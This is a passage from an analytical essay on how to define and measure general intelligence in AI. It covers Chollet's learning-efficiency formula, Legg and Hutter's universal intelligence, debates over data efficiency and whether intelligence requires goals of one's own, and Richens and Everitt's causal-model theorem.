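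Suppose, using invented numbers, that two systems learn an unfamiliar card game, and that the shortest program that plays it at club level is 1,000 bits long. Both start with general knowledge that supplies 200 of those bits. That knowledge, combined with the simplest program that would have played the practice games perfectly, still leaves 400 bits missing. The quick learner takes in the other 800 bits of relevant information the first time it encounters them. The slow learner has to go through the same games repeatedly and, by Chollet's count, receives 3,800 bits before it is ready. The developers of a third system know the game and build in 950 of the 1,000 bits. All three systems reach club level, which has a value of 1.

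| System | *P* | *E* | *G* | Score, *G* ÷ (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Preprogrammed system | 0.95 | 0.05 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 |

The slow learner plays as well as the quick one but scores a quarter as much. The preprogrammed system scores even lower, although its priors and experience add up to 1.0, as the quick learner's do. Its score is lower because its *G* is small, since *G* can never exceed 1 − *P*. A system that starts with 95% of a solution has at most 5% left to work out, and one that starts with the whole solution scores zero.

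Nobody can do this calculation for a real system, because no general procedure exists for computing algorithmic complexity. Chollet therefore recommends comparing systems with similar priors by how much practice each needs to reach the same level on tasks they can all learn. For comparisons with people, he recommends tests that assume only the knowledge infants seem to have about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Somebody must still choose the tasks and the values *V*, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that no way of weighting tasks is uniquely correct still applies to the formula.

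Chollet presents his definition as a useful guide for research and says it is not the one true definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, one speaker doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. A definition's usefulness doesn't prove that broader definitions are wrong. Anyone who claims that general intelligence requires efficient learning therefore has to point to something that slow learners cannot do.

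### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Chollet says human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues reply that "general in a limited sense" is a contradiction in terms. They think evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general because we don't notice what we can't do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever. It is not hard to write a program that plays much better than he does, so they conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are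 bad at it.

They would replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They judge a system by how fast it acquires these skills, so it need not have them at the start. They argue that this gives researchers something to measure, whereas a definition based on doing everything requires an endless list of tests. The proposal is close to Chollet's, but they drop the word "general" and reject his view that human intelligence should be the yardstick.

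As a research goal, this is clearer than most definitions of AGI, but Goldfeder and colleagues don't settle what makes a task useful, or whether "speed" means learning in little time or from little experience. Those two measures can give opposite results. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after imitating about 18 years' worth of human games and then playing 13,300 years' worth of games against itself. The training took far less calendar time than that, so AlphaStar learned quickly when measured by time but extremely slowly when measured by the number of games. By Chollet's formula, which counts information, AlphaStar would be a slow learner, although he allows that other versions could count time, energy or computing instead.

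Goldfeder and his colleagues also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones in practice. A network that trains on unrelated tasks can get worse at each of them, because the tasks compete for the same capacity, and they doubt that one system will ever be the best at folding both proteins and laundry. Recent history supports this prediction less than they suggest. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe how a few neural network designs that handle images, text and tables have replaced separate methods for each. Goldfeder and his colleagues answer that some large models send each input to a specialised part of the network, and so are specialised internally. But a system that contains all the specialists and picks the right one is still general from its user's point of view.

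### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

The mathematical case against generality rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, of which Goldblum and colleagues give a precise version. A learner is any procedure that takes correctly labelled examples and returns a rule for labelling new ones. If there are two possible labels, every learner's accuracy on examples it has not seen is exactly 50% when averaged equally over all possible ways of assigning labels.

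For example, suppose a learner has seen four mushrooms, all edible, and has to label a fifth. The fifth mushroom is edible in half of the possible labellings that agree with the first four, and poisonous in the other half. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right in only half of them. This would still be true if it had first seen a thousand edible mushrooms.

Goldfeder and his colleagues support the theorem by arguing that a system with a finite amount of energy to spend on infinitely many tasks has almost none to spend on each. Both the theorem and this argument count against a machine that is good at literally everything. But neither shows that specialists are better than generalists on real problems, and the specialist also scores 50% in the theorem's average.

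Goldblum and his colleagues explain the poor average by pointing out that almost every possible labelling is noise. If you pick a long string of bits at random, the chance that any program ten or more bits shorter could produce it is at most 1 in 512. But real data contain patterns and compress well, and data from unrelated fields share a tendency towards simplicity. To test this, the researchers rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned the correct labels more readily than random ones. GPT-3, an early language model, also gave higher probability to number sequences that came from simple rules. The researchers conclude that a single learner that favours simple explanations can solve a wide range of problems. Chollet reads the theorem in a similar way. Learning always requires assumptions, and in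 his view the ones we are born with are the source of our ability to learn rather than a limit on it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a related reply publicly in December 2025, after LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's term for ability across all computable environments. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he said brains are still extremely general because they are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He argued that a system with this kind of architecture can in theory learn anything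 computable.

Goldfeder and his colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The appeal to Turing machines is also weak because an old laptop is approximately a Turing machine. Being one therefore can't be what sets people apart.

Hassabis's better argument is that people invented chess, science and the jumbo jet with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. The fact that a chess program plays better than Carlsen shows that people are not the best possible players, but not that their abilities are limited to what evolution prepared them for.

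The two sides disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Both think people can adapt to a very wide but limited range of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* requires any claim of generality to specify both the tasks and the resources the system may use, including computing, memory and the number of examples. Models and people differ enormously in the number of examples they use.

### The dispute over data

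The gap that Freschi pointed out in infants persists in older children. The psychologist Frank (2023) observed that by middle childhood they can quickly master new games and devices with far less data than even small language models need. Patel (2026) quantifies the gap in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. At about 2,000 words an hour, a person hears and reads some 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) before adulthood. The leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens, and even ten trillion would be 50,000 times the human figure.

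Hassabis, who defends the idea of general intelligence, has conceded this point. Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years* quotes him as saying in February 2026 that the brain "doesn't need to ingest the whole of the internet to understand things". The AI researcher Albert Gu sees human learning as proof that a more efficient method exists. In *More learning, less data*, he suggests that a key step would be for models to form more abstract ideas and filter out noise.

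Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks that most recent progress has come from more and better data, and that models have become little better at learning from it. He says that teaching a model each new professional skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model in reinforcement learning may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

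Developers can spread the cost of training a model over every later use, so some argue that its inefficiency at learning hardly matters. Having to read all the world's public code before writing a program would be impractical for a person. A model can do this, and every copy then has the skill, over what Patel expects to be billions of sessions. He accepts that this makes economic sense. But spreading the cost does not make a model an efficient learner in Chollet's sense. It also works best for common tasks, because a skill that is useful to one company for one month will be used in few sessions.

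The other answer is that the comparison is unfair because it leaves out evolution and most of childhood. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice build on nearly two decades of learning about objects, movement and other people, while a new neural network starts with none of this.

The essay's best evidence is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who changed the appearance of a simple platform game. They replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks, disguised the ladders and platforms, and made similar things look different. When they hid the main visual clues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, and their exploration became almost random. In a smaller related game, most such changes left a learning program largely unaffected, because it had never used information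 about what a ladder or a key was for. People had finished the original game quickly largely because they already knew so much about the world.

The experiment shows that prior knowledge matters, but not how much of that knowledge came from evolution. Patel doubts that evolution supplied much. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 or 2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks it more likely that evolution found good ways of learning and that each brain acquires its detailed knowledge during life. Chollet also thinks evolution can pass on very little information, and only if it affected survival and stayed true for a long time. Patel adds that evolution cannot explain why models still need so many examples to learn each new skill, even after broad pretraining.

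Children learn from more than words. The LessWrong essay estimates that if sights, sounds and touch also count as tokens, a child may receive at least as much data as a leading model. Patel's estimate is much lower, in the tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Both he and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, point out that people born blind or deaf receive far less sensory data but are as intelligent as anyone else. The volume of sights and sounds therefore probably isn't what makes people learn quickly.

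Byrnes also proposes a fairer comparison, in which an existing learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours of driving lessons. He says no current algorithm could learn to drive safely this way, and that if one could, self-driving car developers would already have used it. The essay's author agrees that some ideas are still missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of one existing method could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving experience. That would be a great improvement on today's self-driving systems, but two years is still far more than 30 hours.

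Patel calculates that making models bigger would not be enough to close the gap, although bigger models learn more from each example and the brain has perhaps twenty times as many connections as a leading model has weights. He uses a formula that researchers fitted to earlier language models, in which one part of a model's error depends on its size and another on its amount of training data. Making the model infinitely large removes only the part due to size. He estimates that this would cut the data needed for the same performance by a factor of about ten, whereas the gap is a factor of thousands at least. The formula describes average error at predicting text, however, and it may be a poor guide to how quickly a very large model would learn a new job.

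Under Chollet's definition, the gap between people and models is smaller than the raw data totals suggest. His measure of experience counts only information that is new to the system and relevant to the task, which excludes most of the internet when the task is a particular card game. His formula also includes priors, so what people inherit counts against them. The number of training tokens is therefore a poor measure of intelligence as Chollet defines it. Patel's point about new skills is more telling, because it concerns data about the task itself, given to a model that has already had general training.

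### A superb system that learns slowly

A hypothetical system might outperform the best expert at every intellectual task people do today but need millions of examples to learn a new one. It would be generally intelligent by the standard of Chen and his colleagues, but by Chollet's it would score close to zero on all those tasks, because it already has the solutions. Chollet accepts this and says that a system that can do a task from the start should score poorly on it. Many people will find it odd to call such a capable system unintelligent.

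Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, avoids the oddity by using three terms where Chollet has one. Competence is the ability to use explanations to solve problems. Intelligence is efficiency at creating new explanations. A *general* intelligence can keep creating and improving explanations without limit, however slowly. Thomas holds that general intelligences can differ in efficiency, much as two computers can run the same programs at different speeds. The imagined system could therefore be general and highly competent without being very intelligent. On these definitions, a system must be able to keep learning to count as a general intelligence.

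This is a sensible way to divide the terms, but the imagined system is harder to describe consistently than it looks. People's intellectual tasks include picking up an unfamiliar game or a colleague's new method in an afternoon, so a system that can't do this is not superb at everything. Its skills would also go out of date. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* applies this to AI research. A system might match human researchers at first because people have written so much about current methods. If it then discovered a new technique, it would have no textbooks or code to learn from to use the technique well, and it could fall behind people who need fewer examples.

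LeCun has this kind of case in mind when he says that intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* contrasts this with the view of Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project. Vinyals said in May 2026 that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still could not learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs.

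How much slow learning matters depends partly on how easy it is to practice. If a program can check the answers, a slow learner can make a million attempts overnight, and its users may never notice how many it needed. A doctor treating the first patients with a new disease has only a few cases to learn from. Current models can also learn from very few examples in context. If this ability extends to problems unlike the training data, the amount of pretraining is weak evidence against their general intelligence. If it works only when new problems resemble old ones, Chollet's objection that extensive training can produce skill without general intelligence still applies.

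## The view that general intelligence needs goals of its own

In Chollet's formula, the person measuring intelligence decides which tasks count and how much each is worth. Some researchers think a general intelligence must be able to make those decisions itself. Others make the weaker claim that it must have some goal in the world, whoever chose it. The two claims often appear together, but the arguments for the weaker one are much better.

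### A measure built on goals

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They were looking for what existing definitions had in common, and examined more than 70 of them, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). To express their definition mathematically, they use reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a number called the reward, and the agent responds with an action, trying to collect as much reward as it can.

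In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and a player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if the guess is right. The way the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change its guess.

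An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every such environment, added up with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- *π* is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, which determines the observations and rewards that follow each action.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
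- *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K* is the environment's algorithmic complexity in bits. As in Chollet's formula, it makes an exact calculation impossible.

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so success in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts as much as equal success in 1,024 environments that take 20 bits each. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation, because the table helps a little in many environments.

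A high score on Legg and Hutter's measure requires an agent to succeed at an enormous variety of goals, but the environment sets those goals by determining what earns reward. Legg and Hutter compare the agent to an animal in training, which in a narrow sense always has the same goal, getting more treats, but may have to perform a trick one day and solve a puzzle the next. Nobody can explain the trick to the animal, so it also has to work out what the trainer wants. The measure therefore tests how well an agent infers and pursues goals, but not whether it can set its own.

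An agent with preferences of its own would usually score lower because of them. A player of the coin game who liked to guess no heads, then one, then two, in rotation would be right only a third of the time. A theoretical ideal called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It always takes the action with the greatest expected reward and never considers whether the reward is worth having.

An agent can still have temporary aims under this measure. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn and sticks to it. Another earns only 0.2 per turn for 80 turns while it tries things out, then finds a way to earn 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the explorer is behind by 36 to 90, but after 1,000 it is ahead by 936 to 900. An agent that sets out to discover what its actions do may therefore score well, though it explores only as a means to more reward.

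*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier paper by the pair, explains that they included goals in the definition because without any objective, an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences. Observers need some standard of success to tell whether a system is doing well. But an examiner can supply that standard, so it doesn't follow that the system needs one of its own.

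### Goals as a source of feedback

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, considers having a goal the essence of intelligence. In September 2025 he told Patel, in the podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, that a model that learns by imitating text has examples of what people said but no goal, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. Patel suggested that the model's goal was to predict the next word. Sutton replied that this was not a substantive goal, because predicting the text that arrives does not influence it.

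A goal also lets a system learn from steps it takes long before the outcome. A chess program gets only one result, at the end of the game, so it learns to estimate its chance of winning from each position. It could not make this estimate without the goal of winning. If capturing a piece raises the estimate, the program immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. Sutton thinks that someone who spends ten years building a company learns from signs of progress in the same way.

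Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to the common practice of training language models on a human expert's judgment of an answer before anyone has acted on it. If the expert scores cake recipes by reading them, the model learns to write recipes that look good on paper, and it can't discover an excellent one that the expert underrates. The model can discover such recipes if people bake the cakes and report how they taste. Silver and Sutton call these reports grounded rewards because they measure a consequence in the world.

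Their main example of a system that learns this way is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through trial and error with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The solutions to open problems that OpenAI published in 2026 also fit the argument, since a program can check a proof without human judgment. But the models that produced them had also learned from a great deal of human mathematics, so the solutions are not clear evidence that learning from experience works better than imitating people.

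None of this requires a system to choose its own goal. Sutton told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary". It might be winning for a chess program, nuts for a squirrel, or pleasure and the avoidance of pain for animals in general. He would also reward a system for understanding its surroundings better, but a designer could build that in too. Silver and Sutton let the user set the goal. The user might say "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn this into a reward calculated from heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then help correct the calculation.

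They also mention an argument that a single reward could be enough to produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal can require many skills in a complicated world. A squirrel that only wants food still has to climb, jump and remember. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton admired how squirrels get into a bird feeder whatever obstacles people put around it. If the argument is right, a system could be generally intelligent while only ever pursuing one goal that it did not choose.

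Sutton's claim that having a goal is part of what intelligence means is open to an objection based on his own interview with Patel. He said that anyone who predicts what will happen in the world, and then sees what happens, has a standard of truth. A system could therefore learn whether its beliefs are right without wanting anything from the world, though it could not learn what to do this way. Goals are necessary for judging actions, but Sutton gives no separate reason why a mind that only understood things could not be generally intelligent.

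His complaint that language models have no goals also applies mainly to pretraining. He accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, because people give it that goal. Developers now use automatic checkers to train models on programming as well.

Silver and Sutton's argument is about how to reach superhuman ability. They grant that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human capabilities to a competent level, and they say that language models have "a sweeping level of generality". This implies that a system can be general before it learns mainly from its own goals and experience, but that it probably can't go far beyond people in important fields until it does.

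### Goals that make a curriculum

If other people set all of a system's tasks, it learns only what they think to set. Children depend less on their teachers because they spend much of their time inventing problems and trying to solve them. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Colas, Karch and colleagues review attempts to build machines that do the same, which they call autotelic agents, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". According to the developmental approaches they describe, an agent must set its own goals to explore an open-ended world and build up a wide repertoire of skills there.

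A goal, as Colas and his colleagues define it, has two parts. One is a compact representation, such as the sentence "the red block is on the blue block". The other is an achievement function, which measures how close the world is to matching that representation. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent only has to learn how to achieve goals. An autotelic agent must also learn to represent goals, generate them and measure its own progress. Its training goes roughly as follows:

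1. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a goal from its own range of possible goals, as *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes.
2. It acts on a policy, a rule for choosing actions that takes into account both the goal and the current situation.
3. It scores the result with its own achievement function, so nobody else has to supply a reward.
4. It uses the score to improve the policy, and in some designs to change which goals it is likely to draw next.

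Suppose a robot arm can pick up a block 95% of the time. Its success at stacking two blocks has risen from 10% to 30% in a week, and it has never tied a knot. If it chooses goals on which it is improving quickly, it will practise stacking. Once it can stack two blocks reliably, it will stop improving at that and move on to three, so its tasks get harder without anyone planning the sequence.

*Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) calls this a self-curriculum. It recommends expressing goals in language, because an agent can then form new goals by combining words from familiar ones. An agent that knows how to open a box and how to find a key can set itself the goal of finding a box or opening a lock.

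Experiments give some support to the idea that a varied curriculum is necessary. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes POET, a system that trains many agents, each in a simulated terrain that changes over time, and occasionally moves an agent to a different terrain. Some agents eventually cope with terrains that are too hard to master by training on them directly. Agents can therefore learn a difficult skill by practising tasks that don't look like preparation for it.

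However, an evolutionary algorithm, rather than the agents, invented POET's terrains. The result shows that learners benefit from a well-chosen variety of tasks, which a good teacher could also provide. The argument for letting learners choose their own tasks is strongest where no teacher could foresee what they will need, as in new research or a particular household.

How far an autotelic agent chooses its own goals is also debatable. Colas and his colleagues point out that engineers can often convert an agent with externally supplied goals into an autotelic one by moving the goal-generating process inside it. The robot arm sets its own goals in a modest sense, because its designer did not decide that it should stack blocks this week. But the designer did decide that it should prefer goals on which it improves quickly. The arm can't question that preference, whereas a mathematician who notices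 that she is picking problems because they give quick results can ask whether that is a good reason.

Hughes and his colleagues make a broader argument about open-ended systems, which go on producing things that are both new and instructive. Their definition imagines an observer who watches a series of products, such as designs or game strategies, and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The letter **E** stands for the expected value. The system has to meet two conditions:

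$$\text{Novelty: for all } t \text{ and } T > t, \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \mathbf{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbf{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

$$\text{Learnability: for all } t < t' < T, \quad \mathbf{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbf{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, there is always a later product that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the series makes the later products easier to predict.

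A television showing random noise fails the test of novelty, because a viewer soon learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely and then has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the set to random channels, the viewer may go on being surprised, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. An inventive series of aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to an advanced alien.

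Taken literally, the learnability condition is very strict, since a single product that taught the observer nothing would violate it. Hughes and his colleagues apply it more loosely to real systems. Their best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. During training, it kept finding new strategies that surprised and beat expert players, even though they could study its earlier ones and improve. AlphaGo was therefore open-ended, but only at Go. The researchers considered large models trained on fixed collections of data general but not open-ended, because an observer who had learned the patterns in the data would eventually stop being surprised.

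That verdict dates from 2024 and looks less secure now. Hughes and his colleagues already allowed that a model might overcome the limit by using its context to recombine ideas and testing them with some outside check. OpenAI's ten mathematical results of 2026 were new to mathematicians, who can learn from the proofs. Ten results can't show that new ones will keep coming indefinitely, but it is hard to argue that anyone who knew the training data could have predicted them.

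Hughes and his colleagues argue that a superhuman intelligence must be open-ended because, by definition, it does many things at a level no human can match. They describe AGI separately, as human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, and don't make open-endedness a condition of it. Open-endedness also doesn't require a system to set its own goals. AlphaGo's only goal, for example, was to win at Go, and its designers chose it. The researchers mention agents that set their own goals as one promising way to build open-ended systems, along with other methods such as evolutionary algorithms.

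### Goals that come from staying alive

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) makes a more radical argument, based on biology. It adopts a list of the characteristics of general intelligence that includes defining and adjusting one's own goals, so anyone who accepts the list accepts this requirement by definition. But the paper also argues that general intelligence depends on finding new uses for things, which is impossible without goals of one's own.

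They start from the fact that organisms make and repair themselves. Enzymes drive the chemical reactions that keep a cell going, and the cell makes the enzymes. An organism falls apart if this stops, so some things around it are good for it and others are bad. In their view, this is how goals arise, and even bacteria have them because goals don't require consciousness. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, likewise argues that living systems can set their own goals because they make themselves, and that this separates them from algorithms.

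An organism's goals determine which opportunities it notices. A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but someone with a different goal might use it to open a tin of paint or wedge a door. An engine block can be used as a paperweight or to crack coconuts on its corners, but nobody could deduce the second use from the first. Roli and his colleagues conclude that no list of an object's possible uses could be complete.

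They argue that a program can only combine the objects, properties and rules that its designers have given it, explicitly or not. They compare this to building with Lego, where the bricks can be put together in a huge number of ways, but a person can also cut them up or tape them together. A robot that wants to open a coconut might knock against an engine block by accident and register that it is hard and sharp. But it could not tell that this brought it closer to opening the coconut, while pushing the block to the left did not. They conclude that no system equivalent to an ordinary computer can have true general intelligence, with or without a body.

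The weak point is the step from "nobody can list all the uses" to "no program can find a new one." A chess program has no list of all possible games, yet it finds moves nobody has played before. Roli and his colleagues expected a similar objection, that neural networks find patterns their designers never specified. They reply that the training data and the algorithm still limit in advance what a network can discover. But if that limit covers everything a network could ever produce, no discovery by a machine could count against their argument.

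Claude Fable 5.2 turned a keyboard into a games console for Ethan Mollick. Mollick gave the model the goal, and the model had no needs that the games would satisfy. If this counts as finding a new use for an object, as it ought to, then finding a new use does not require having goals of one's own.

The claim that organisms can do things no computer could do is also doubtful. Legg and Hutter wrote that there was no evidence that a computer could not in principle simulate the physical universe. A computer that could do so could also simulate an organism discovering how to open a coconut. Roli and his colleagues need a reason to think this impossible, and the open-ended variety of uses for an engine block does not provide one.

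*How Organisms Come to Know the World* also says that an AI system's inputs wholly determine its outputs, whereas an organism's actions depend partly on its own history. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, replied that a language model has a history too, since its weights result from its training and its context records the current session. That is a fair answer about history, but it doesn't address the point that nothing is at stake for the model, which won't go hungry if it fails at a task.

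Needs in this sense are not enough for general intelligence, since bacteria have them and nobody thinks bacteria are generally intelligent. Organisms also don't choose to need food, so their most basic goal is as fixed as the reward in Legg and Hutter's measure. The biological argument may show how goals can matter to the one who has them, but it gives much less reason to think that solving problems requires goals that matter in this way.

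### Generality without an agent

On the opposing view, a general intelligence only needs to be able to do whatever work it is given. In *The Holon System*, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) define artificial general intelligence as "work on command". By that standard, someone who can take on any new job is generally intelligent, even if they would never have thought of the job themselves. Chen and his colleagues make a similar point with the Oracle of Delphi.

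The researcher Eric Drexler described a fuller version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could become general as a collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and medical advice, with no single agent pursuing its own goals through all of them. One service would develop new ones when a customer needed something the existing services couldn't do. The range of tasks would keep growing in response to what people asked for.

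In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues went further and proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities to show its uncertainty. The system would not favour one future over another. Sutton's point about prediction supports this proposal, because such a system could learn from its mistakes by comparing its forecasts with what happened, without having a goal in the world.

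One objection is that somebody still has to notice which questions are worth asking. A hospital whose staff raised concerns only when questioned would be dangerous, however good their answers were. Deciding what is worth doing also looks like a cognitive task, which was a difficulty for Chen and his colleagues.

But a hospital manager could ask a Scientist AI which problems on the wards most deserve attention, and it could give a reasoned answer. Colas and his colleagues quote a definition from psychology of a goal as a mental representation of something in the future that an organism is *committed* to approaching or avoiding. A system could do the intellectual part of setting goals, judging which are worth having, and leave the commitment to someone else. This seems the best reply to those who think general intelligence must include setting goals. They can still insist that the commitment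 is essential, but they then need to explain what it adds to intelligence rather than to initiative.

The proposals by Drexler and Bengio show that general intelligence without an agent is a coherent idea, but neither is a working system with that breadth. They are weaker evidence about how to build one, and engineers may still find that they can reach that breadth only by training systems to act, as Sutton expects. A system without goals can also easily be made part of an agent. A user could keep asking a Scientist AI which action would most increase a company's profits and have a simple program carry out each answer. The combined system would pursue a goal even though the Scientist AI had none.

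Roli and his colleagues think general intelligence requires goal-setting, but they doubt that anyone should want a machine capable of it. They say an AGI that chose its own goals would by definition not share our interests, and might be impossible to control. The worry about control is reasonable, but choosing its own goals doesn't by definition prevent an AGI from sharing our interests. A friend who chooses her own goals may still choose ones that suit us both.

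### Whether trained goals can be a system's own

Roli and his colleagues argue that a program never chooses what to aim for, because its designers choose the function that scores its performance, even when it learns without a particular task. On this view, if a language model decided to study prime numbers without being told to, the choice would still belong to its developers, because training produced whatever led the model to choose that subject.

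The usual reply is that human goals have outside causes too. A mathematician may love prime numbers because of her genes, an inspiring teacher and the kinds of result that win prizes. Evolution gave her the hunger and curiosity she started with. If an outside cause were enough to make a goal somebody else's, nobody would have any goals of their own, so a goal's origin alone can't determine whose goal it is.

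How precisely someone else fixed the goal may matter more. Parents who raise their daughter to love music influence what she will want, but they don't decide what she will compose. If they had drilled her to play one sonata whenever a bell rang, they would have chosen the sonata. Similarly, developers might reward a model for solving one particular kind of problem, or they might encourage a general curiosity that leads it to questions they never thought of and so did not choose.

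People can also change their minds about what they have learned to want. The daughter might decide at thirty that music was her parents' dream and become a nurse. A model can criticise its own aims during a session, but if its weights stay fixed and nothing stores its conclusions, the next session will start with the old aims. This difference from people has more to do with memory than with where the aims came from.

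A mind can be shaped on purpose without being any less intelligent, though the sceptic might object that developers shape a model on purpose while evolution had no purpose. If scientists had selected a child's genes so that she would grow up to love prime numbers, and she became a great mathematician, we might wonder whether her love of primes was entirely her own. We might also blame the scientists, but we would have no reason to think her less intelligent.

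## How well models solve problems unlike their training data

Whatever its goal, a system can reach it in an unfamiliar situation only if something it learned earlier still holds there. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that copes well with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned which things there cause which others.

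### The causal-model theorem

Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment. Suppose she uses temperature to judge who has an infection, and everyone on the new ward has taken a drug that lowers fever. If she knows that infection causes fever, she will realise that a normal temperature no longer rules out infection. She can't learn this from her old records alone, because they show only that fever and infection occur together, and they could look the same if fever caused infection.

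Richens and Everitt measure how well an agent copes by its regret, the amount by which its average result falls short of the best possible one:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

- *U* is the utility, a number for how good the outcome is.
- *π* is the agent's policy, and *π\** is the best policy for that environment.

Suppose someone can change any variable in the environment, for example by fixing its value, shifting it by a constant or adding noise. If the agent's regret never exceeds a small δ under any mixture of such changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model. A causal model is a diagram of which variables affect which, with a probability for each effect. For small δ, the errors in those probabilities are at most proportional to δ, and they disappear when δ is zero. The proof shows how to extract the model by varying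 the mixture of changes, noting where the agent switches decisions, and calculating the probabilities from those points.

Richens and Everitt also show that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for any goal involving the same variables. This could explain why training on a narrow objective sometimes produces broad competence.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed. This makes the agent's task easier, so an agent that copes with unknown changes needs at least as much causal knowledge. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, and it fails in a few finely balanced environments where some variables make no difference to the average outcome. Finally, it assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment. This holds for diagnosis and prediction but not for playing a game or moving around a room, although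 Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to such cases.

The theorem also covers only changes to variables that were already there. It therefore applies to a familiar ward whose patients have taken a new drug, but not to a new domain such as the garage in the household robot example, where the objects themselves are unfamiliar. It also sets a very high standard, because the agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable. A system can cope with fewer changes using partial causal knowledge. Experiments are needed to find out whether today's models have such knowledge and how much change it lets them handle.

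### Altering familiar tasks

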